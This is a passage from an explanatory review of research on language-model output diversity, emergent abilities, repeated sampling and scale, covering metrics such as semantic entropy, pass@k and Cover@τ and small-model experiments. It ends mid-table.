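Post-training reduces variety partly by removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss in variety remained, so most of it had come from eliminating errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the correct answers themselves had become much more alike.

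In creative writing, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about seven completely different ones. After post-training, this fell to between two and three, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept the variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

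Shypula and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about post-training by counting only variety among good outputs. In both programming and story writing, models trained on human preferences produced more of this variety than base models or models trained only to imitate examples. The preference-trained models' valid programs were more alike, but so many more of their programs were valid that the total variety was greater. A base model's wider range is therefore useful mainly to someone who can easily discard the failures.

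*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, by Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), keeps the two kinds of creativity apart. At each step of a *MacGyver* solution, the model proposed ten possible next steps, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. The measure of divergent creativity was *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of a group C. It is zero if all the proposals mean the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads over more groups. For convergent creativity, a panel of AI judges rated the finished solution's feasibility, safety and effectiveness.

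| Model | Semantic entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely ideas | Task fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 8.9 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.96 | 7.1 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 33B | 2.17 | 8.8 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 8.4 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 8.0 | 0.51 |

The 405B Llama was almost twice as good at the task as the 8B model, but the two models had nearly the same semantic entropy. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models fulfil tasks better without exploring more widely. The two measures were only weakly related, so a model can score well on one without scoring poorly on the other.

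The flat result is less informative than it looks. With ten proposals, semantic entropy can't exceed 2.30 (using natural logarithms, as in the third column), and all five models were fairly close to that limit, so the test could miss an increase. It also measures variety in the next step, and different first steps can still lead to the same idea. *NoveltyBench* compares complete answers instead, and found a large drop in variety between the same two Llama models.

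### Can prompts or temperature restore the variety?

Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one is an effective way to get more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. When each model gave eight answers to each of the 100 handwritten prompts, its answers were roughly as varied as those from eight of the researchers. This is a modest standard, since all eight worked or studied at one institution. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers helped only slightly.

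Those three models can produce more varied answers than they normally do, but the experiment included no small models for comparison. Springer and colleagues tested prompts on models of several sizes. Asking for several different stories in one conversation increased variety and stopped it from declining with model size in Llama. In Qwen2.5, larger post-trained models still produced less varied stories than smaller ones. In both families, the base models still produced more varied stories than the post-trained models.

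Raising the temperature seems to help larger models less. In the cue-word task, novelty hardly changed with temperature for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it rose more for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. This may be because post-training makes some choices almost certain. If there are only two possible words, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduces an 80% probability to about 72%, but a 99.9% probability only to 99%.

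Higher temperatures can also make the writing worse. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the novelty of OLMo 7B's output rose with temperature at first, then fell as the writing deteriorated. Springer and colleagues found that raising the temperature beyond a certain point made their ordinary post-trained models' stories worse without making them more varied.

Stopping a reasoning model from writing a chain of thought does not help either. When Karouzos and colleagues did this, accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks, but the answers remained about as similar as before, except in creative writing, where variety increased slightly.

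Changing the parameters directly is more promising. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) increased the values of parameters that were important for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise". Across six post-trained models from 3B to 14B, answers became less repetitive, and people rated the models' suggested uses for a brick, a paperclip and a fork as more original, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The suggestions also became less useful.

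## Does size create abilities or make rare successes common?

Prompts, temperature and post-training can all change how often a model of fixed size gives an unusual answer. A small model that misses an idea may therefore be unable to produce it, or may produce it only rarely. Extra attempts can make up for the smaller size only in the second case. Researchers have studied this by looking for sudden jumps in scores as models grow and by giving small models thousands of attempts at each problem.

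### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tests on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extending the smaller models' results. These are some of their examples:

| Ability | Where it appeared |
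|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 13B |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 175B |
| Answering exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 175B, Chinchilla 70B |
| Doing better at maths problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA 68B |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM 540B |

Accuracy can rise steeply with model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a case in which accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

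The last row of the table shows that a failure at one size doesn't mean larger models will fail too. GPT-3 was no better than guessing on that test even at 175B parameters, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540B without the redesign they had suggested. The size at which an ability appears can also vary. Chinchilla is less than half the size of GPT-3 but also did well on the exam questions, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to let abilities appear at even smaller sizes.

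### How a steady gain can look like a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself ten times:

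| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

From the first row to the second, the model gets much better at each step, but its score rises by only 11 points. From the second to the third, it improves half as much at each step, but its score rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

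Small tests make rare successes even easier to miss. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each puzzle will solve none out of a hundred about 90% of the time, and a score of zero makes it look unable to solve them at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation with multiplication and addition problems on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Scores jumped as the models got larger when an answer had to match exactly, but the same answers showed steady improvement when the researchers counted wrong digits instead. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

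They then looked at the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other checking only whether the model's preferred option was correct. They also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual progress. On six tests, they found that as small models grew, they gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation of sudden jumps in scores was incomplete, because jumps also occur in multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick one option, not match a long string.

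A score that gives partial credit isn't always a better measure. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Similarly, a plan for the pool puzzle with nine good steps and one impossible step leaves the debris in the pool. The jump in usable answers is real, even if the underlying skill grew steadily. Berti and colleagues also note that some tasks, including translation from French to English, showed jumps even under scores that give partial credit.

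Where the explanation holds, the model in the first row of the table has the ability but is unreliable. It would have a 62% chance of getting all ten steps right at least once in a thousand attempts, and about a 95% chance in three thousand.

### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Some jumps remain even with a continuous score, which changes only slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave twelve tests to each copy saved during training.

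On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss (the measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in the two languages, models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb.

For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option, and again found a threshold. The result was less clear with a third measure, the Brier score, which had begun to improve before the threshold. This score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It can improve without the model getting any better at picking the right option. With four options, a model that puts 100% on one at random averages 1.5, while one that puts 25% on each scores 0.75.

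Models of different sizes did equally well on the tests when their loss was the same. Performance depended on how well a model had learned to predict text, and adding parameters is only one way to improve that. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of between 300 million and 6 billion parameters on no more than 500 billion tokens each. These stayed near chance on the four harder tests, but the 1.5B and 6B models in the main experiment, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, passed the threshold. Someone who tested only the briefly trained models might have concluded that models of those sizes lacked the ability.

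More training text can't always make up for fewer parameters. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, unlimited training text removes the last term, but a model with N parameters still can't reach a loss below E + A/N^a. If an ability requires a loss lower than that, no amount of the same kind of text will produce it in that model, so size would have a true effect. The 2.2 threshold was not below this limit for the 1.5B model, and it applies only to this training text, since losses from different families are not directly comparable.

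Loss is also an average, so it can hide sudden changes on individual examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that models improve abruptly on many examples at different times during training, but that the average loss still changes smoothly.

### Luck in training

Another explanation is that a jump is real, but the model size at which it appears depends partly on luck. A number called the *seed* determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained tiny models with hundreds of seeds at each size. The training examples were additions of numbers with up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

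At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that added the longer numbers well and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which is a continuous measure. Models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, so there was also a minimum size.

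Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Qwen2.5 base models. They replaced some of the final parameters with random values, using 80 seeds for each size, and then trained the models on news articles mixed with 10% exam questions. The 0.5B models split into two groups, while all the 1.5B models scored at about chance level or better. However, the two groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply in multiple-choice format, which has little to do with reasoning.

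Developers usually release only one model of each size, so a comparison within a family can make an ability look impossible for small models when some of them would learn it. Suppose 30% of small models and 80% of large ones would learn a certain trick if the developer repeated the training many times. In a comparison of one model of each size, only the large one would have the trick 56% of the time, both or neither would have it 38% of the time, and only the small one would have it 6% of the time.

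### The debate in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, there was evidence of both gradual and sudden change as models grew. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes Sun and Wang's analysis of two collections of models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. The analysis found no sudden jump with size on any of twelve tests, although the gains were uneven and sometimes reversed. Combining so many models may hide jumps that happen at different sizes in different families. The survey also covers work by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with short biographies. The models began to learn the facts in the biographies only above a certain size, and this threshold also appeared in the loss.

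Other researchers question whether a graph of scores can settle whether size creates abilities. Berti and colleagues report in their survey that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description explains its behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose testing instead whether the parts of a system together carry information that no part carries alone. This test doesn't depend on how researchers score the answers, but it also doesn't show whether a smaller model could have solved the same problem.

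### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Repeated sampling tests more directly whether a small model can solve a problem at all. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The models are now old, but few experiments have given several sizes of one family so many attempts.

Google's Gemma 2B solved 0.02% of problems from programming contests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a collection of competition-style math problems, Pythia 160M solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Someone who saw only the single-attempt results would probably conclude these models couldn't do the tasks.

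Brown and colleagues plotted coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, against the number of attempts, using a logarithmic scale for attempts. Models from one family produced curves of similar shape, with the weaker models' curves shifted to the right. On this scale, the shift means that a weaker model needs a fixed multiple of a stronger one's attempts to reach the same coverage. If it needs 20 times as many to solve 30% of the problems, it also needs about 20 times as many to solve 50%.

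That is what we would expect if size made rare successes common. Two sizes of Llama 3 show the same effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculated these results from Brown and colleagues' data:

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 27% | 48% |
| MATH, 10,000 attempts | 98% | 98% |
| School maths (GSM8K), one attempt | 77% | 93% |
| School maths, 10,000 attempts | about 100% | about 100% |

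The 70B model's 21-point advantage on MATH disappeared. The 8B model solved 126 of the 128 test problems at least once, so the 70B model could have solved at most two that the 8B model did not.

With a fixed amount of computation, the smaller model also did better on the two maths tests and a set of formal proofs, but the 70B model was almost always more efficient on the programming contests. Extra attempts seem to substitute for size better on some tasks than on others.

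None of the eight Pythia models solved any contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the training text contained too little code. If so, neither a 170-fold increase in size nor thousands of attempts could make up for the shortage of code.

### What 7.1% coverage means

Gemma's rise from 0.02% to 7.1% sounds like evidence that almost any problem will yield to enough attempts. A simple calculation suggests the opposite. If the model had the same 0.02% chance on every contest problem, its coverage after 10,000 attempts would be

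1 − (1 − 0.0002)^10,000 = 0.86

or 86%. The observed figure is 7.1%, so the model's chances must have varied enormously from problem to problem. For example, a chance of about one in 350 on 7.1% of the problems, and practically none on the others, would produce both of the observed results. Most of the problems therefore lay almost wholly out of reach. Even a chance of one in 10,000 would usually have been enough for a success, since the model would then solve the problem 63% of the time.

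The same applies to Pythia 160M. If it had a 0.27% chance of solving each MATH problem on every attempt, it would have solved almost all of them over repeated attempts, but 43% remained unsolved.

Bay and Yearick prove that when problems differ in difficulty, real coverage is always lower than the coverage calculated from the average chance of success. Suppose a model has a 0.04% chance of solving one problem and no chance of solving another, for an average of 0.02%. After 10,000 attempts at each, it will almost certainly have solved only the first. Its expected coverage is therefore about 49%, while the calculation from the average gives 86%.

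Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the same idea to explain why coverage rises so slowly. On a single problem with a chance p of success, the chance of failing every time is (1 − p)^k after k attempts, which shrinks quickly. Over a whole set of problems, coverage often follows

−log(coverage) ≈ a / k^b

where a and b depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. If b were 0.3, halving that share would take about ten times as many attempts, and halving it again would take ten times as many again. The researchers show that a small share of problems with chances extremely close to zero can produce this pattern. The model solves the easier problems early, and progress then depends on ever rarer successes.

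A model that fails a problem 10,000 times could still have a chance as high as about 0.03% of solving it on each attempt. In principle the chance is never quite zero, because a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write any solution. Saying that a small model cannot solve a problem is therefore meaningful in practice only for a stated number of attempts.

### Why many attempts can flatter a small model

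A model can reach a correct answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) describes a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. A hundred random guesses from those 30 answers would have a 97% chance of including the right one for any given problem. Qwen2.5 7B solved every problem in the set at least once with about 8,000 attempts, which is little evidence that it understands probability.

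Some researchers therefore limit the number of attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32, because with more attempts, models are more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are harder to tell apart. But so few attempts would miss most rare ideas.

Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading 105 chains of thought from Llama 3 8B that led to answers marked correct on school maths problems. More than 90% were sound. Even among the 15 from problems the model got right at most a tenth of the time, 11 were sound and only one was clearly faulty. The other three were for a problem whose official answer was wrong. The 8B model sometimes gave that wrong answer and received credit for it, while the 70B model never gave it in 10,000 attempts, so the smaller model's higher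 coverage on that problem came from the error in the official answer.

That check involved a much stronger model than Pythia 160M and easier problems than those in MATH, so we can't use it to estimate how much of Pythia's 57% was luck. The contest results are harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to produce the right output for several inputs. But the software that checks programs can also be wrong. Of 122 contest problems with known solutions in Python, 35 had supposedly correct human solutions that failed the tests. In a collection of real software faults, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. A model that makes many attempts has more chances to benefit from such an error.

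### Measures that require reliability

Dragoi and colleagues propose *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose model X has a 50% chance on every problem, while model Y always solves half the problems and never solves the others:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
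| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

X can solve more problems, but Y is more dependable on those it can solve. Pass@k favours X because it is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

The measure weights all levels of reliability equally when k = 1, but when k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on levels below 5%. At k = 100, it therefore barely reflects whether a model can repeat its success.

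A model can solve many more problems occasionally than it solves reliably. On five types of maths problem, Qwen2.5 7B was right in 8.3% of its attempts. It solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time.

Requiring a model to succeed reliably can exclude new ideas that it finds only rarely. A model that proposes clamping the skimmer in the tongs once in a hundred attempts has found a creative solution, but any required success rate above 1% would exclude it. CoT-Pass@k is better for detecting new ideas because it counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. This can exclude lucky guesses while keeping rare insights, provided that someone can judge the reasoning accurately.

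### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

A correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if we can recognise it. For formal proofs and many programs, software can check every attempt. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults and used the projects' own tests to check the results. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system then available fixed 43% with a single attempt.

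Without such a check, extra attempts soon stop helping. Two common ways to choose an answer are to take the most frequent one or to have a separate model score them all. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama 3 8B's attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the biggest improvement from any of their methods for choosing an answer was from 40.5% to 41.4%. That is still below the 48% that the 70B model achieved with a single attempt.

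Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, with enough attempts, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. More attempts then add nothing, and if that answer is wrong, they make the wrong result more certain. In 256 attempts at each of 500 maths problems, Llama 3.2 1B found the right answer at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting chose it for only 45%.

This gives the larger model an advantage that coverage does not show. Both sizes of Llama 3 eventually found the official answer to nearly every school maths problem, but voting, which picks the most common answer, was right for 97% of the problems with the 70B model and 87% with the 8B model. The larger model therefore left fewer problems where someone would have to search its answers for the right one.

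Voting is even less suitable for creative problems, because an unusual solution is unlikely to be the most common answer. If a small model produces the clamped skimmer once and "swim down with the tongs" 99 times, a vote will choose swimming. The rare answer is useful only if a person, a program or another model can recognise that it works.

### What would show that a smaller model cannot solve a problem?

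A problem-by-problem comparison would be convincing evidence that size creates abilities if the larger model repeatedly solved some problems that the smaller one never solved. Average scores can't show this, because two models with equal coverage may have solved different problems.

The result is stronger when the smaller model has had more attempts. If the larger model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the smaller one fails 10,000 times, the larger one is probably at least 600 times more likely to succeed on each attempt. A 70B model needs only about nine times as much computation per token as an 8B model, so it would not make sense to make up that difference with extra attempts. The comparison should also use several prompts and temperatures, since a poor choice of either could hide a small model's ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research suggesting that supposedly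 emergent abilities may come partly from how well models use the worked examples in a prompt.

If we already have a correct solution, we can measure chances of success too small to find by sampling. We feed the solution to each model and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. A 200-token solution with an average probability of 90% per token has a total probability below one in a billion. This total is a lower limit on the chance of success, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. If the total rises steadily with size within a family, the larger models are probably making a rare solution common, but if it barely changes and then jumps, the ability more likely appears at a threshold size.

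Researchers should take the usual precautions about training text and distillation, and train the smaller model until more text hardly lowers its loss. Ideally, they would also train each size several times to rule out an unlucky random seed, but this is affordable only for tiny models, not for one with 70 billion parameters.

Even then, the result would apply only to the models as currently trained. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes sampling from the current model and does not predict or limit what it could do after further training. Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent is a separate question.

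## What do models trained from scratch show about size?

When two released models give different answers, the cause may be their size, their training text, distillation from a larger model or the random seed. Researchers who train their own models can rule out most causes other than size, because they can train every size on the same examples, repeat the training with several seeds and keep a complete list of the training data. With that list, they know exactly which answers are new to the model, which is almost impossible to establish for Llama or Qwen. The drawback is that the models are tiny and the problems are artificial, usually built from meaningless symbols so that outside knowledge can't help.

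In these experiments, larger models recall facts better and combine them more reliably. Size helps less consistently with analogies, and larger models still show a trade-off between novelty and usefulness. The number of layers and the training method sometimes matter more than the number of parameters.

### Ideas as paths on a map

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro and colleagues represented knowledge as a *graph*, a set of points joined by links. Each of the 17,576 points stands for a concept and has a three-letter name, from AAA to ZZZ. The graph has 52,728 links, an average of six per concept. Each link is labeled with one of 26 lowercase letters, which stands for a type of relationship.

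A prompt names two concepts and asks for a path between them that includes some labels and avoids others. These conditions are a simplified version of the demands on a real idea. For example, a plan for an experiment has to include a fair comparison and avoid equipment nobody can afford.

Suppose the prompt asks for a path from CAT to SUN that includes a link labelled r and avoids any labelled k. The graph has a direct CAT–k–SUN link, as well as the links CAT–m–BEE, BEE–r–OAK and OAK–t–SUN.

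| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| CAT–k–SUN | Fails, because it uses the banned label and lacks the required one |
| CAT–r–SUN | Fails, because the graph has no such link |
| CAT–m–BEE–r–OAK–t–SUN | Works |

In general, a path along real links from the start to the end works if

I ⊆ L and X ∩ L = ∅

where L is the set of labels on the path, I is the set of required labels and X is the set of banned ones. The model's overall score is

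creativity = average of (U × N)

over all the prompts, where U is a path's utility and N is its novelty. A path that breaks the conditions has no utility. If the working path had a utility of 2 and a novelty of 3 (values invented for this example), it would score 6. The other two answers would score 0.

The training examples covered individual links and many longer paths of up to ten steps. The researchers kept the test's pairs of concepts out of them, so a model had to assemble a path instead of repeating one.

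### Fewer invented links

Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters, based on OpenAI's early GPT-2 design. Scores rose with size. At the two smaller sizes, nearly all failures involved a link or concept that doesn't exist, like CAT–r–SUN. At 100 million parameters, these errors were much rarer and only slightly more common than invalid paths, which the researchers describe as logical inconsistencies.

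Much of this improvement may come from memory. Only about one in 2,900 random pairs of concepts is linked, so guessing hardly ever works. Recording every link and label would take about 930,000 bits. The smallest model has roughly one parameter per bit, and the largest has about a hundred. Listing the relevant links in the prompt would show how much of the gap between sizes comes from knowing the links and how much from planning a route through them.

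A model's shape also mattered. At 100 million parameters, the best models had about 8 layers, while those with 2 to 4 layers or 12 or more did much worse. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that shallow models can't carry out enough steps in sequence and that deep ones are too narrow to represent many concepts at once.

But they kept the number of layers times the width roughly constant, and the number of parameters in the layers is proportional to the number of layers times the *square* of the width. Doubling the layers and halving the width therefore halves these parameters, so the deepest models may have done worse partly because they were smaller.

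The researchers also used a lower learning rate for larger models, so size was not quite the only difference between them. The choice was sensible, since a single rate would suit some sizes better than others.

### Novelty falls as conditions are added

At all three sizes, the models' paths became less novel as the prompts added conditions, and the decline was no smaller in the larger models. The researchers measured novelty relative to the average for one-step paths with the same number of conditions. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the novelty of Qwen2.5's code fell or levelled off as the model grew.

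The evidence from Schapiro and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that the trade-off is a fundamental feature of today's language models. Every added condition rules out some paths, so even a perfect solver would have fewer unusual ones to choose from. Varshney had already derived a mathematical limit of this kind in 2019 for combining ideas in general. Comparing the models' paths with the most novel ones a search program could find would show how much of the decline comes from the models rather than from the added conditions.

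Each model also gave only one answer per prompt, built from the most probable token at each step, so the test would have missed any less probable answers that were more novel.

The researchers suggest that the same trade-off explains why language models' research ideas often look original but prove impractical. That is possible, but their experiment used three-letter symbols, so it can't test this explanation.

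### How large is large enough?

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest model that could do a task as well as any larger one. Their models learned individual facts from a graph and then had to infer missing ones, choosing from ten options. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather.

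With enough training, the best possible score depended only on the graph. A model of limited size could reach that score, and larger models could only match it. When larger models were trained for too long, they kept getting better at the training facts but got worse at the missing ones. This is called *overfitting*, and stopping training earlier avoids it. Some cases of inverse scaling may therefore come from the length of training rather than from size.

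The model size needed grew in proportion to the graph's complexity, which the researchers measured by the uncertainty in following its rules from one point to the next. At best, a model could reason over about one bit of this uncertainty for every 125 parameters.

Increasing model size therefore improved results only up to a point that depended on the problem. But every right answer in this test follows from fixed rules, so the test measures inference more than creativity.

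### Combining facts and drawing analogies

Analogies are closer to what people usually mean by a creative idea. When an atom is compared to the solar system, the proton corresponds to the sun because each relates in a similar way to the things around it. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares making analogies with the simpler skill of composing known facts, such as working out that Alice is Carol's grandmother if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father. A *transformer* is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

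In their standard set-up, two groups of ten symbols share the same pattern of relationships. The models learned facts about the relationships within each group, some two-step combinations of those facts, and most of the correspondences between the groups. They then had to work out the remaining combinations and correspondences. The standard model had one layer, and the researchers varied its *width*, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

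The ability to compose facts improved steadily with size, but the ability to draw analogies did not. Models with a width of 64 almost never learned analogy, those with widths of 128 and 256 succeeded more often, and at 512 it again became harder to learn.

The researchers found a possible reason inside the models. When a model succeeds at analogy, the same step leads from each symbol in one group to its counterpart in the other:

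counterpart ≈ symbol + f

where all three are lists of numbers and f represents the instruction to switch groups. A model that has learned this step can apply it to a symbol whose counterpart was not in the training examples. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to fit the training examples without arranging its symbols like this. A four-layer model trained with the standard settings did largely lack the arrangement.

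They also warn that the poor results of deeper models may come from the training settings. All the models in the main comparison had the same learning rate, and when they tried other rates, deeper models became good at analogy. They didn't repeat this test for models of different widths, so the learning rate could also explain the difficulty at a width of 512.

The comparison may also use very few test questions. With ten symbols in each group, there are only ten correspondences to learn, and the standard settings hold out a tenth of them, or just one, for testing. The results are averages over three training runs, so luck could account for much of the difference between widths of 256 and 512.

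Other settings mattered as much as size. Moderate *weight decay*, which keeps a model's parameters small during training, helped models learn the analogy sooner. The highest strength tested prevented them from learning it, though they could still compose facts. In a version with 1,000 types of relationship, the models learned the analogy and then lost it as training continued. The apparent effect of size could therefore depend on when training stops.

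### When a model has too few layers

Better training settings can't make up for having too few layers for a task. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied problems that require following a chain, such as finding c given that a = 3, b = a and c = b.

In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called *attention* copies information from one position in the text to another. Under simplified assumptions about attention, Muşat proved that the stretch of the chain whose information has reached the final position can at most triple with each layer. A chain of D steps therefore needs at least log₃(2D) layers:

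| Steps in the chain | Minimum number of layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 13 | 3 |
| 40 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 7 |

Muşat presents this as a strong argument against the view that emergent abilities are only an effect of how models are scored. For this task the threshold is real, and a model below it can only guess. But the threshold is in depth, not total parameters, so making a shallow model wider wouldn't help, and a deeper model with fewer parameters might succeed.

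The minimum is also too low to distinguish between current models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, enough by this formula for a chain of more than 900 trillion steps. The true requirement is higher, because the proof ignores how hard the task is to learn and the limits on how much information a layer can handle.

Muşat trained 64 transformers with 1 to 8 layers on three-step chains, using only the last item in each chain as the target. All of them failed. Another 64 were trained with every item in the chain as a target. These learned the early steps first and then built on them, and later steps needed more layers. Extra depth therefore helped only when the training included easier problems leading up to the hard one.

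*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a similar dependence on data. A 12-layer GPT-2 model succeeded at three-step questions with 5 times as much training data as for two-step questions, and at four-step questions with 20 times as much. The larger GPT-2 models still needed rapidly growing amounts of data. Models also needed more layers to answer questions with more steps.

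### Planning the punchline first

Some creative tasks require planning the ending before writing the beginning. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a joke about what kind of shoes spies wear, with the answer "sneakers". The writer has to think of "sneakers" first, because that word connects shoes with spies, even though it comes last in the joke.

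In their artificial version, symbols belong to groups, and each group has a "parent" symbol. The training examples list two members of a group followed by their parent, and the model has to write new examples of the same kind. Other tasks involve finding triangles in a graph, or writing shuffled lists of links that form a circle or a line. The score combines correctness, novelty and diversity:

score = number of different valid outputs that are not in the training data / number of outputs

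Suppose a model writes 100 outputs. If 40 copy training examples, 20 are invalid, and the other 40 include only 25 distinct outputs, the model scores 0.25.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training encourages a shortcut. Both members come before the parent, so the model can predict the parent by looking up what they have in common. It therefore never learns to choose the parent first, and has to learn which members go together pair by pair. With 10 parents and 100 members in each group, that means learning 99,000 ordered pairs instead of 1,000 links between members and parents. Most of the failures were copies of training examples.

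An alternative is to train the model to predict all the tokens at once, without giving it the earlier ones. This raised the score of Google's Gemma 2B almost fivefold on the group and triangle tasks. It helped a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters much less or not at all, perhaps because this kind of prediction is harder for small models to learn. The two models come from different families, and Google had already trained Gemma on ordinary text, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

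However, a *diffusion model* scored up to five times as high as the ordinary GPT-2 model with about the same number of parameters. A diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds. The smaller size was therefore not the main obstacle on these tasks, and a different training method could bring the improvement people often expect from a larger model.

The researchers also tried putting a random string of characters before each training example and a new string before each test output. The models then gave varied outputs even when the program always chose the most probable token. Without the random strings, Gemma produced almost nothing that was both valid and new, even when the program sampled at random. The researchers could therefore make Gemma's outputs more varied by changing how randomness entered the process, without changing the model's size. They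 don't know why random strings help, or whether the strings would help with real writing.

### Inside an 8B and a 70B model

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, looked for effects of size inside released models instead of training new ones. For each token, a model calculates a list of thousands of numbers called a *hidden state*. Anderson recorded these hidden states while an 8B and a 70B Llama model worked on problems in four subjects, then counted the independent directions needed to describe 95% of the variation between problems. A lower count means the model represents the problems more compactly.

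| Subject | Problems | Directions, 8B | Directions, 70B |
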